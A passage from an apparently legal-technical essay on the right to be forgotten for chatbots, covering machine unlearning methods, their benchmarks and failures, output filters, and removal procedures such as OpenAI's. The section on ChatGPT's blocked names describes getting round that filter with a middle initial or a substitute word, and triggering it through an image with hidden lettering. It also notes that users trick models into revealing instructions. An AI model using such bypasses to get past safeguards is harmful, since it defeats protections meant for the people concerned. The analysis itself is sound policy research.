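A chatbot that answers a question about a named person assembles information about them at least as much as a list of search results does, and the user doesn't have to open a page. The CJEU was concerned about this effect in *Google Spain*, so the reasons for delisting also apply to the chatbot's answer, whether the chatbot fetched the information or its model memorised it. The public's interest in the information is no stronger when a model replaces the list.

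But he may have to make several requests. Even if Google delists the newspaper's report, the newspaper can leave it online, and a chatbot that uses a different search index may still fetch it. If the chatbot's operator blocks the page, the model could still answer from its weights. Each company decides for itself as a controller, so one may grant a request that another refuses.

The outcome would change if the chatbot got the facts wrong, for example by turning the theft into an armed robbery. The man could then also ask for rectification, and the court record would clearly prove the error. The doctor has no such proof against the blog's bribery accusation. If a chatbot repeats the accusation accurately, its operator can argue that *TU and RE* requires evidence of manifest inaccuracy. This argument is much weaker if the model invented the accusation, because the Court excused search engines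 from investigating other people's pages, and here there is no such page.

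## Can information be removed from trained weights?

Delisting works because a search engine keeps a separate record of each page. Its index maps words to the documents that contain them, as Staufer explains, so Google can stop showing one address in searches for one name and leave everything else alone. Anyone can check the result by running the search, and Google can restore the link if it made a mistake.

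Training on the newspaper's report of the theft conviction changed many of the model's weights very slightly, and training on other documents changed the same weights. The weights therefore contain no separate record of the report that the developer could find and delete. Instead, the developer can train a new model without the report, repeat only part of the training, adjust the finished weights until the model stops producing the information, or edit the single fact.

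The developer also has to know what to remove. Someone who wants Google to delist a link sends it the address, but unlearning methods start from a list of material to forget. Staufer points out that these methods don't help anyone find out which facts about a person a model has memorised. If a model invented an accusation, there is no material to list.

### Retraining without the data

The surest method is to delete the report from the training text and train a new model from scratch, because the report cannot affect the weights of a model that never trained on it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often call this method the "gold standard".

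To remove information by retraining, the developer pays for a complete training run and discards the old model. It could save money by handling requests in batches, but the GDPR normally gives a company one month to act on a request, which it can extend by two months. A developer that relied on retraining would therefore need a new model every one to three months.

Finding the right documents is also difficult. A search for the man's name will return pages about other people who share it and miss a report that calls him only "the former cashier". Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem with photographs. A company that has to delete someone's pictures must decide whether that covers family photos, or a stranger's photo with that person in the background.

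### Training in shards

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which gives the same guarantee with less computation. The developer divides the training data into shards, with each document in only one shard, and trains a separate model on each. To answer a question, the system combines the models' outputs, for example by majority vote. When someone asks to delete a document, the developer retrains only the model for that document's shard. The developer can also save the weights at several stages of training and restart from just before the document was added, which makes retraining for a single request up to 1.5 times faster on average.

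With 20 shards, one deletion request requires retraining one shard, or 5% of the original work. The saving shrinks quickly as the number of requests grows. A random deletion misses any given shard with probability 0.95, so K deletions handled together should affect about 20 × (1 − 0.95ᴷ) shards.

| Documents to delete | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of the original training work |
|---|---|---|
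| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

The table counts documents, but facts about one person usually appear on many pages, which a random division spreads across many shards. If 20 pages mention the man's conviction, the developer would have to retrain about 13 shards to fulfill his request alone.

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are more than three requests per shard, or 60 requests across the 20 shards in this example. They thought this limit was acceptable because experience with search delisting suggested that people would ask to remove only about one record in a million. But a millionth of a billion-page collection is 1,000 pages, enough to affect all 20 shards.

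Using more shards would speed up retraining, but each model would then learn from less data. With more than 20 shards, accuracy fell by over five percentage points even on simple tasks. On ImageNet, a harder task in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, 20 shards made retraining only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. The share of photographs for which the right category was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced such losses considerably, but that model would need retraining too if the public data included the disputed document.

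A developer could also group documents that are likely to attract deletion requests. If it kept crime reports in two or three shards, it would retrain those often and the rest rarely. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this idea for groups of users and warned that it could make a model less fair to people who are more likely to request deletion.

Their experiments used classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, so their outputs can be combined by vote. A chatbot built this way would have to run 20 language models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, for every answer. SISA also has to be in place before training starts. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer therefore can't apply it to an existing model such as Llama 3.

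### Raising the loss on the target text

Most unlearning research on language models studies ways to change the weights after training. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step on the text the model should forget.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a text. The loss is near zero for a text the model has memorised perfectly and grows as the text becomes less probable. Gradient ascent changes the weights, θ, to increase the loss on the target text:

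θ ← θ + η∇L_forget(θ)

Here ∇L_forget(θ) is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. Because these steps also damage the rest of the model, researchers usually add other text that the model should retain and look for weights that minimise −L_forget(θ) + λL_retain(θ), where a larger λ protects the retained text more. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), gives a general version of this formula that covers most methods of this kind.

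A few hundred steps of unlearning on a small amount of text take far less computation than a training run, but it is hard to know when to stop. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of each correct token in a 50-token passage from 0.99 to 0.9. With random sampling, the model then recites the passage in 0.5% of tries instead of 60%. Despite this drop, software that always picks the most probable token would recite the whole passage, because the correct token is still the most probable one at every step.

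Because the loss has no upper limit, raising it too far can make the model produce nonsense. Researchers have developed gentler alternatives. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the target text as a rejected answer and uses a frozen copy of the model as a reference point. Another method trains the model to respond "I don't know".

### Editing a single fact

Editing targets one association, such as the link between the man's name and the theft. Staufer describes methods that look for the layers or individual units that contribute most to recalling a fact, then change or disable them. These methods need no retraining and affect few weights.

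Editing suits corrections better than deletions. A developer can replace a wrong date of birth with the right one, but has no correct fact to substitute for a conviction that the model should no longer mention. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly said it couldn't correct a public figure's date of birth, which is a little surprising because researchers had published ROME, a method for editing single facts, in 2022. But a method that works in a laboratory may still be unreliable in a large commercial chatbot.

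An edit can also miss connected facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that no longer states Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is in. Similarly, a model might stop calling the man a thief but still name the prison where he served his sentence.

In *FIT to Forget* (2026), Xu, Du and colleagues, who also led the survey, criticise editing methods for assuming that a fact sits in a small part of the network, when traces may remain elsewhere. They used one such method, PISCES, to make 300 successive removals from Llama-3-8B. Afterwards, the model solved none of the school mathematics problems in a standard test, compared with 59% for a reference model. It scored 26% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, about what guessing would achieve. Other editing methods may perform better.

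### How researchers test for forgetting

The best-known test, TOFU, uses question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers train a model on all the pairs, try to remove some, and compare the result with a model trained only on the others. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. MUSE uses real news articles and the *Harry Potter* books, and checks separately whether a model can recite the text and whether it can answer questions about it. RWKU tests the removal of facts that models learned about 200 famous people in their original training.

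These tests use fictitious or famous people, so they leave out the private individuals who are most likely to need information removed. Private individuals make most of the delisting requests that Google receives. A developer may also not know how many pages about them it trained on.

Results on one test may not carry over to another. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) tested a method called O³ in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*. O³ leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small module, which a detector activates for questions about forbidden topics. On the TOFU test, a Llama model with 3 billion weights kept almost all of its usefulness but still predicted 91% of the tokens in the answers it was supposed to forget. On the RWKU test, O³ suppressed the answers well, but the model's usefulness score fell from 0.50 to 0.06.

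### Information that comes back

Many tests use direct questions about the forgotten fact. Qian and colleagues also asked indirect questions, such as ones a model could answer by ruling out alternatives or reasoning backwards from a false consequence. They applied six unlearning methods to three models with 8 to 32 billion weights and measured how far accuracy fell.

The unlearning method NPO reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 72% on direct questions but by only 27% on questions that required backward reasoning. A newer method, PALU, reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 80% on direct questions and not at all on backward ones. Gradient ascent showed the opposite pattern, reducing Llama's accuracy more on backward questions (89%) than on direct ones (72%). A developer that tests only one kind of question can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much information was removed.

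Compression can also restore information that unlearning removed. People often compress open-weight models to run them on cheaper machines, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which leaves only 16 possible values. Unlearning usually changes weights by small amounts to avoid damaging the model, so rounding can give a changed weight the same value it would have had without unlearning.

How much removed information returns when a model is compressed depends on the removal method and the text. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports tests of a new removal method on the MUSE benchmark, using 4-bit compression. For the news articles, compression raised the score for word-for-word recall from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score for answering questions about them from 19.4 to 28.8. For the books, recall hardly changed and the question score fell.

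Researchers have made some progress on this problem. *KUDA* (2026) reports that another method's results largely survived both 8-bit and 4-bit compression, though the 4-bit models became somewhat less useful. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that looks for weights that still produce little of the forgotten text when their values change slightly, so that rounding does less harm. The method achieved a large improvement by perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights.

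Further training is harder to guard against, because a customer may do it for unrelated reasons. Bogen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed a model's knowledge of biological hazards and then recovered it by training the model on harmless, unrelated material. In the fine-tuning experiments on commercial chatbots, training on some books likewise exposed memorised text from others. A company that keeps its weights private can at least repeat its tests whenever it compresses or retrains the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't test every version that other people make. Someone who retrains a downloaded copy could unknowingly restore the information about the man's conviction.

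### One request after another

A removal method that works once may fail after repeated requests. Belieni and colleagues split the removal of ten TOFU authors into five requests of two authors each. They also tested their own correction, which restricts each new change to avoid disturbing earlier ones. The table gives their results for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, whose initial usefulness score was 0.599.

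| Method | Usefulness after 1 request | Usefulness after 5 requests | After 5 requests, with the correction | Tokens of forgotten answers still predicted, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.524 | 0.159 | 0.461 | 63% |
| NPO | 0.584 | 0.496 | 0.532 | 56% |
| "I don't know" training | 0.562 | 0.037 | 0.465 | 59% |

The correction prevented the collapse, but the models still predicted more than half the tokens in the answers they were supposed to forget, compared with 97% before unlearning. Some of those tokens are words such as "the", which any competent model can predict.

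A layer of the network multiplies its input, x, by a matrix of weights, W. If a later change to the weights, ΔW, satisfies ΔWx = 0 for every input from an earlier request, the layer responds to those inputs exactly as before. To make the correction, Belieni and colleagues store the main directions of these inputs and remove them from every later change.

With this protection, each request can reserve up to 256 directions in a layer, so eight requests could fill a layer with 2,048 inputs, and the developer could then no longer change it. Reserving fewer directions leaves more room but weakens the protection. Belieni and colleagues warn that their method is not certified deletion and does not by itself satisfy any legal duty.

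*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on MUSE's news articles. After four unlearning requests, the NPO variant SimNPO had cut the model's score by 37% on related news it was supposed to retain. Adding a step that separates the forgotten material from the rest reduced the loss to 3%, but forgetting became weaker with each request.

*FIT to Forget* tested the longest series, 300 removal requests covering made-up personal information, copyrighted text and harmful content. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each model matched one that had never trained on the removed material, with 1 as a perfect match. Plain gradient ascent scored 0 on Llama-3-8B after 60 requests because the model's answers had become useless. Their method skips repeated content, chooses a gentler or harsher technique for each request and changes only the most relevant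 quarter of the layers. On the same model, its score fell from 0.90 after 60 requests to 0.73 after 300, and the model's general knowledge was almost intact. On the larger Qwen3-14B, it scored 0.89 at both points.

Part of the damage comes from words that the requests share. If hundreds of people ask a developer to remove reports of their convictions, most of the reports will contain words such as "court" and "sentenced", and each removal makes those words less probable. Skipping similar requests avoids this, but two reports can differ in little but the names, which the developer has to remove. Xu and colleagues therefore run a second check before skipping a passage that resembles an earlier one.

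These results are encouraging for research but fall far short of what a service like Google's needs. Google recently received about 3,400 delisting requests a week, so 300 would arrive in less than a day. *ICCU* (2026) describes updating a model after every request as impractical and assumes developers will process requests in rounds. It also notes that forgetting a person means removing their birthplace, parents, works and other linked facts, so one request can involve a lot of work.

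### Does removing the data remove the answer?

Bogen and colleagues argue that people confuse the goals of removal and suppression. Removal means that certain data had no influence on the weights, while suppression means that certain information doesn't appear in the answers. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other, because a model may still hold a passage it no longer recites, or produce something close to a passage it never trained on.

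One example given is a phone number, which a model might generate after retraining because it has learned what phone numbers look like. This is possible, but the example is weak because the chance of guessing seven unknown digits is one in ten million, and a user would have no reason to trust the guess.

CommonCanvas is an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the training set included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. Similarly, a developer could delete the newspaper's report but leave a forum discussion from which the model learns of the conviction. A user can also supply the missing information by pasting the report into a chatbot, and the model can then discuss it as if the developer had removed nothing.

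In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained the model again from scratch. The retrained model still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted text that only partly matched, the figure fell to about 1%.

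The passages that survived had near-duplicates or shorter overlaps elsewhere in the training text, or were easy to predict, such as counting sequences. All seven researchers also co-wrote *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, so their results are not independent support for its argument. The results also limit that argument, because although deleting a single page is not enough, a thorough search for copies can prevent nearly all word-for-word recitation. The experiment did not test whether a model could still state the same facts in different words.

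Removing true information could also make a model more likely to produce false information. If the model no longer has any facts about the man but users still ask whether he has a criminal record, it may make one up, and an invented robbery would be worse for him than the real theft. A developer would have to remove the report and also train the model to respond that it has no information about him.

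Bogen and colleagues conclude that judges and regulators should require reasonable best efforts rather than perfect results. They think a company that removed the data it could find and suppressed related answers should not face a massive fine if something similar still appeared. They also suggest that suppression is often what people want. This is probably true of the man with the conviction, but suppression would not satisfy someone who objects to a company using their data at all.

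Other researchers disagree about how much unlearning should help a developer legally. Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that people can demand full retraining, would not accept a best effort that leaves the data's influence in place. In *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue that even perfect unlearning comes too late if the developer copied the training data unlawfully. They compare it to returning stolen goods, which may reduce a thief's punishment but doesn't undo the theft. They contrast this view with that of Marino and colleagues, who see unlearning as a possible way to comply with regulation.

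The comparison with theft is convincing for past copying if that copying was unlawful, which courts are still deciding. Utsunomiya and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the weights remain an infringing copy after unlearning because someone could still extract the work. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the unlearned model responds to every prompt as a model retrained without the work would, so no prompt could extract more from one than from the other. Their objection about extraction does apply to real unlearning methods, which fall short of this ideal, and to filters that leave the weights unchanged.

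### Proving that something is gone

A person who has a link delisted can check the search results, but someone who asks for information to be removed from a model can only question the model. A refusal or a wrong answer doesn't prove that the information is gone. Grasshoff and colleagues report that there is no standard way to verify unlearning.

With retraining or SISA, an auditor could inspect the training records to confirm that the developer left the document out. Approximate methods leave no such record, so the developer has to show that the information doesn't come back when someone tries to recover it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a set of tests for models that handle both images and text, combines three checks: compressing the model, training it further on related material that doesn't contain the test answers, and examining its internal activity. For the last check, researchers train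 a simple classifier to predict the forgotten answers from that activity. If the classifier succeeds for people it wasn't trained on, the information is still in the model, even if the model never states it.

Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee instead. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) develops one for a series of deletion requests, but assumes the requests do not depend on the models the company has released. That assumption rarely fits complaints about chatbots, because people usually complain after seeing what a chatbot generated about them.

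A developer has to check more than the weights. Xu and colleagues note in their survey that the same information may survive in the documents a chatbot retrieves, in temporary copies, or in an AI assistant's notes on earlier conversations. The conviction could therefore reappear in an answer even after the developer had successfully changed the model.

Removing information can also draw attention to it. Grasshoff and colleagues describe attacks that compare a model's answers before and after unlearning, some of which recovered the deleted data with high confidence. Anyone who kept the earlier release of an open-weight model can compare it with the new one, and can also keep using it.

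## Could filters and removal requests do the work of delisting?

Delisting hides a link in searches for a person's name but leaves the page online. The law could similarly require chatbot companies, after a valid request, to keep specified information out of their answers, even if it stayed in the model's weights. That would probably satisfy the man convicted of theft twenty years ago.

### Four places to intervene

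A company can change which pages its chatbot fetches, the instructions the model receives, the output the user sees, or the data used to train its next model.

Retrieval is the easiest to change. The service can leave out the newspaper's report when someone asks about the man by name but still use it to answer a question about thefts in his town, which is almost exactly what delisting does. CNIL, the French data-protection authority, accepts in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that people can exercise their rights over a separate store of documents that a chatbot consults. It tells them to contact whoever added the documents, which may be a company that licensed the model. But the chatbot may still answer from its weights.

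Operators usually give a model hidden instructions before the user's question, and Zhang and colleagues tried putting removal requests in those instructions. They first asked ChatGPT whether two people in a famous scandal had met, and it generated the date and place of the meeting. They then added an instruction to respect an approved request to remove information about their relationship. ChatGPT declined to answer, but it explained that someone had made an approved request about the relationship, which revealed much of what the request was meant to hide.

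Better wording might prevent that, but users can also trick a model into ignoring or revealing its instructions, which is harder to fix. Thousands of requests also won't fit into every prompt, so Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping them in a database and looking up the relevant ones. They call this method a "band-aid" and warn that a company relying on it alone may still break the law, because the data remain in the model.

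An output filter runs outside the model, so users can't turn it off with a prompt. The simplest kind searches each answer for specific text, such as a name. A more capable kind uses a second model to judge whether the answer states the barred claim in any wording. Kawrani and Joshi, two law students at Nirma University in India, object that filters control only what the model expresses, while the information still influences the model. Delisting has a similar limit, since the page stays online.

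The developer can also leave the report out of the text for its next model, but training a model can take longer than the month that the GDPR normally allows. Zhang and colleagues note that Meta trained its first LLaMA model between December 2022 and February 2023. To find the right pages, a developer could ask people for web addresses and index its training text by address, as CNIL suggests. It would also have to keep a record of the man's request, or its software could collect the same report again the next time it gathered text from the web.

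### What OpenAI offers

People can already ask OpenAI to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers if they believe it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate, according to the company's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. These grounds closely follow the *Google Spain* judgment. A person making a request doesn't need an account, but has to supply links to chats that contain the information, precise reasons for removing it, and proof of identity such as a government ID.

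The links may be hard to get. A man who hears from a neighbour that ChatGPT called him a thief can ask it the same question, but he may get a different answer.

OpenAI weighs several factors for each request, including the person's public role, the age and sensitivity of the information, and whether it came from an official source. For a conviction, it considers how much time has passed and whether the information reflects the outcome of the proceedings. The man has a reasonable chance on these criteria, as he would with Google. The doctor whom a blog falsely accuses of taking bribes has a worse chance, because OpenAI says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". He would need reliable evidence that the accusation is false.

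Someone whose request fails can complain to a data-protection authority. A successful request doesn't affect search engines or other websites. It also may not affect products that other companies build with OpenAI's models, since OpenAI promises only to keep the information out of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI doesn't say whether it does this with a filter, a change to the model or some other method.

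### The names ChatGPT would not output

In November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name David Mayer came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

Ars Technica traces the practice to Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had generated a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was actually a whistleblower who had exposed corporate misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, a law professor, had written that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him. Scorza, an Italian data-protection regulator, had publicised his own GDPR requests to OpenAI. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*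 infers that OpenAI blocked Scorza's name in response, but notes that most explanations of the list of blocked names, including Ars Technica's, were speculation.

Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, asked OpenAI and describes its answer in an essay for The Atlantic, reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025). OpenAI told him that it blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because ChatGPT repeatedly generated false information about those people. Zittrain had never complained, but the company had spot-checked some professors' names around 2023 and apparently disliked what ChatGPT generated about him. David Mayer's name was on the list by mistake, and OpenAI removed it.

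This filter was much cruder than delisting. It hid true information along with false, so ChatGPT could no longer tell anyone that Hood was a whistleblower. It also affected everyone who shared a blocked name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Yet the block was easy to avoid. Zittrain found that ChatGPT worked normally if it included his middle initial, or if the user told it to write "banana" instead of his name. The block did not apply to companies using OpenAI's models through its programming interface.

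Strangers could also exploit a name filter. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put David Mayer's name in barely legible lettering in an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website owner could perhaps keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to the text. A removal duty would be harder to abuse if it covered only information the chatbot supplies, not documents that users provide.

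The filter sometimes acted after ChatGPT had already displayed a few syllables of Zittrain's name. A company can avoid this by checking each answer before showing it, but that would slow the service for everyone. If it checks while the text is appearing, the user may read the conviction before the filter removes it.

OpenAI told Zittrain that the block was a patch from early 2023 and that it planned to build something more refined. The episode is good evidence against blocking whole names, but it doesn't show that filtering a particular claim about a particular person would work as badly.

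### How many lawful answers would a filter block?

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, and 100 of them state the man's conviction. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the other answers would stop 99 of the 100, but it would also block 9,999 lawful answers. Fewer than one in a hundred blocked answers would contain the conviction. For half of them to contain it, the filter could wrongly block only about one in 10,000 lawful answers.

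More requests would make this much worse. If a thousand people each had a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of lawful answers, and the errors were independent, only about one lawful answer in 23,000 would get past all the filters (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

The company can avoid most of these errors by checking for the conviction only when an answer contains the man's name. Suppose 1,000 of the million answers contain the name, and 80 of those state the conviction. The check would miss the other 20 barred answers, which spell his name differently or call him "the former cashier".

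| What the filter does | Barred answers stopped, out of 100 | Lawful answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every answer for the conviction | 99 | 9,999 |
| Checks for the conviction only in answers with the name | 79 | 9 |
| Blocks every answer with the name | 80 | 920 |

The second filter stops almost as many barred answers as a complete block on the name, but only about a hundredth as many lawful ones. It could catch some of the remaining 20 barred answers if it also looked for the name in the user's question, because an employer who asks about the man by name may get an answer that refers to him only as "he".

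Namesakes cause a different kind of error. A filter that looks for the man's name and the word "theft" will also hide the theft conviction of a politician with the same name. Delisting avoids this because Google reviews a particular page and can see whom it concerns. A chatbot filter would need further details, such as the man's town or year of birth, which the company would have to store. Even then, the details help only if the chatbot's answer contains enough information to tell the two people apart.

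The 99% catch rate is also generous. A filter may catch "convicted of theft" but miss "left his job after money disappeared from the till". It may work poorly in languages other than English, or miss a name written in a different alphabet. If 30 of the 100 barred answers were in languages where the filter caught only 80%, it would stop about 93 instead of 99, even if it checked every answer.

Users can also ask again. If the filter has a 1% chance of failing each time, someone who asked the model for the conviction 69 times would have an even chance of seeing it at least once. But delisting has never stopped determined people either. If the purpose is to protect the man from casual searches, a filter that usually works may be enough.

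In one respect, filters work better against faithful reproduction than against fabrication. The conviction is a fixed fact that the filter can look for each time, whereas a model that has invented one crime may later invent a different one. In Robby Starbuck's case, a filter for the alleged assault accusations would not have caught the one about a shooting. To prevent new fabrications, the company would need a broader rule, such as blocking accusations of crime against a named person unless the chatbot has found a source.

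### A 48-hour rule for intimate images

American law already requires fast removal of intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives certain platforms 48 hours to remove such images, including realistic fakes made with AI, after the person shown sends a signed request. The request must include enough information to find the image, a short statement of the person's good-faith belief that they did not consent, and contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies.

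The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing this rule on 19 May 2026. According to the FTC (2026), penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, and platforms should be ready to show that they comply. The agency suggests giving each request a tracking number.

Chatbots mostly fall outside the rule. According to FTC guidance, it applies to businesses that primarily provide a forum for users' material. It also covers services that regularly publish or make available intimate images without consent. In a warning letter, the FTC applied this second category to "nudify" services, which create fake nudes.

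A 48-hour deadline would be hard to apply to accusations and convictions. Once a platform has identified an intimate image, software can find identical copies, but a chatbot can word the same accusation in many ways. A company dealing with the man's request also has to weigh his privacy against the public's interest in his past, while a platform doesn't have to decide whether an intimate image is "true". Two days might be enough for a fabrication that the company can check quickly, such as a court case that doesn't exist.

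The Act also encourages platforms to remove images when in doubt. It protects a platform from liability for removing a lawful image in good faith, while a platform that leaves up an unlawful image risks a penalty. The Act gives the person who posted the image no procedure for objecting. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that such images cause serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". Her criticism would apply more strongly to a similar rule for accusations, because people often have the most reason to suppress true ones.

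### Proposals for a removal duty

CNIL's recommendations come closest to a complete procedure. Under them, the developer filters the information out of answers until it can train a new model without that information. If retraining would be disproportionately expensive, the developer can rely on the filter for longer. The developer should test for the information with its own prompts as well as the person's.

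CNIL would let companies weigh the harm to the person against the cost of the remedy. For example, a developer may in principle refuse to retrain a large language model for a public figure, but if an insurance model reveals how much a claimant received, its controller must in principle offer a solution.

Volokh proposes that companies check an accusation after a complaint and block it if it is fabricated, which can also serve as a removal duty. The table compares these two proposals with OpenAI's procedure and the American rule for intimate images.

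| | OpenAI's procedure | CNIL's recommendations | Volokh's proposal | Intimate-image rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a request must show | Chats, reasons and identity | Enough detail to find the data, such as revealing prompts | A specific false statement that the company can check | The image's location and a good-faith statement of no consent |
| Who decides first | OpenAI | The controller | The AI company | The platform |
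| Deadline | None stated; normally one month under the GDPR | One month, with up to two more | Fairly promptly | 48 hours |
| Scope | ChatGPT's answers | Training data, and models that contain personal data | The reported accusation | The image and known identical copies |
| Appeal | Complaint to a data-protection authority | The same | A defamation lawsuit | Report to the FTC; none for whoever posted the image |
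| Proof of compliance | None stated | Evidence that a filter is effective and robust | Evidence of reasonable steps | Records showing compliance |

No single procedure suits every complaint. Volokh's procedure works for fabrications because the company can check them, but it doesn't help the man, whose conviction is real. OpenAI's and CNIL's can cover his case. Neither solves the doctor's problem, because a company has no good way to find out whether he took bribes. A court could decide that, and the company could then block the accusation based on the judgment.

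CNIL accepts filters if the company shows that they are effective and robust, by which it means that nobody can get round them. Delisting doesn't meet that standard, and no filter on a general-purpose chatbot is likely to. A maximum failure rate would be more realistic. If a chatbot still revealed the conviction in 1% of its answers about the man, a test of 300 such answers would turn up no failures only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). An auditor who found no failures in 300 answers could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below 1%, though only for the kinds of questions and languages tested.

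CNIL also prefers general rules to a blocklist of people who have complained. For example, software could detect names in answers and replace them with pseudonyms. This makes sense for a medical or customer-service tool that doesn't need to reveal personal data, but a general chatbot that replaced every name could hardly answer questions about history or politics. CNIL limits its preference for general rules to cases where producing personal data isn't the purpose, and accepts a secure blocklist in other cases. The blocklist must be secure because anyone who obtained it would learn whom and what to look for. Blocked answers can also reveal who has complained.

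Other proposals would regulate how developers build models. Higa, Bedikian and Costa (2025), in *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead*, doubt that takedown can work for AI, partly because nobody can trace every answer a model has given and make its recipients delete it. Delisting has a similar limit, since it doesn't recall pages that people have already read. They favour combining unlearning, training on users' own devices, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an individual's data are hard to infer. These methods may reduce how much personal information a model holds, but they don't settle what the man should send to a company or when it has to reply. Higa and colleagues also describe California's Assembly Bill 1008, from September 2024, which extends deletion rights to AI systems capable of outputting personal information, but they are unsure how effectively the state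 will enforce this.

Kawrani and Joshi want the law to rely less on deletion and more on lawful data collection, traceable sources and audits. They use the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* as an example of how little deletion can change. Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated books it had downloaded, but the settlement applied to the stored files, not the trained models. Their proposals would make it easier to trace an answer to its source, which would help the doctor and a court. The man would still need a removal duty, because his conviction may already be in the weights of a model whose developer obtained the report lawfully.

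There is no agreed test for unlearning, as Kolpakov also notes in *The AI right to unlearn*. That is a good reason to judge whether a developer has met a removal duty by the chatbot's answers, which outsiders can test.

None of the procedures in the table gives the public a say. If a company wrongly blocks a true report about a politician, users may never find out that anything is missing. Zittrain suggests an independent record of how companies intervene in their models. He cites Lumen, a Harvard database that lists legal demands to remove Google results, although it doesn't yet cover privacy requests. Publishing privacy requests would expose the people they are meant to protect. Companies could instead publish totals and let independent auditors examine individual decisions in confidence.

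### Models that anyone can download

All these procedures assume that a company can change what users receive. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't control which pages that copy retrieves, what instructions it receives or what it outputs. The developer could supply a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model could leave it out. The filter would also need a list of names and barred claims, so every download would reveal who wanted information hidden. Scrambling the names would offer limited protection, since anyone could scramble a name in the same way and look for a match.

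CNIL recommends that developers provide updated versions of their models and, if necessary, require users by contract to run only a regularly updated version. It also says developers should encourage people to delete or replace older versions. A business that wants to keep its licence might comply, but a hobbyist with an old copy has little reason to. According to Kawrani and Joshi, the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion would even let authorities order the erasure of an entire model in some cases, but such an order would not remove copies on other people's computers.

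A duty on later versions would still help. If the developer leaves the man's conviction out of its next release, people who switch for better performance also stop using a model that contains it. The effect would be gradual, and it would not reach models other developers had already built from the old weights.

Lawmakers could achieve more by regulating the services that run open-weight models. A company that offers such a model to the public controls its instructions, retrieval and output, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, so it can run the same filters even if it didn't train the model. An employer looking up a job applicant is more likely to use one of these services than to install a model.

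The man would still have to persuade each service separately. If 20 services each had a 90% chance of granting his request and decided independently, the chance that all of them would grant it would be only 12%. Zittrain expects that if people use many different models, bad answers will be harder to correct in one place, but each answer will carry less authority and do less harm. The second prediction is less certain, because an employer who reads that an applicant is a thief may not ask another chatbot.

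## What would each liability rule do to accuracy, speech and competition?

Judges have to fit chatbots into rules made for newspapers and websites, but legislators could choose a rule for chatbots. They could make a developer liable for a false statement from the start, as a publisher is, or only after a complaint. They could also limit liability to careless or defective designs, or grant immunity. The choice would affect what companies build, what users can find out and who pays for the harm.

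### Who can prevent a false answer most cheaply?

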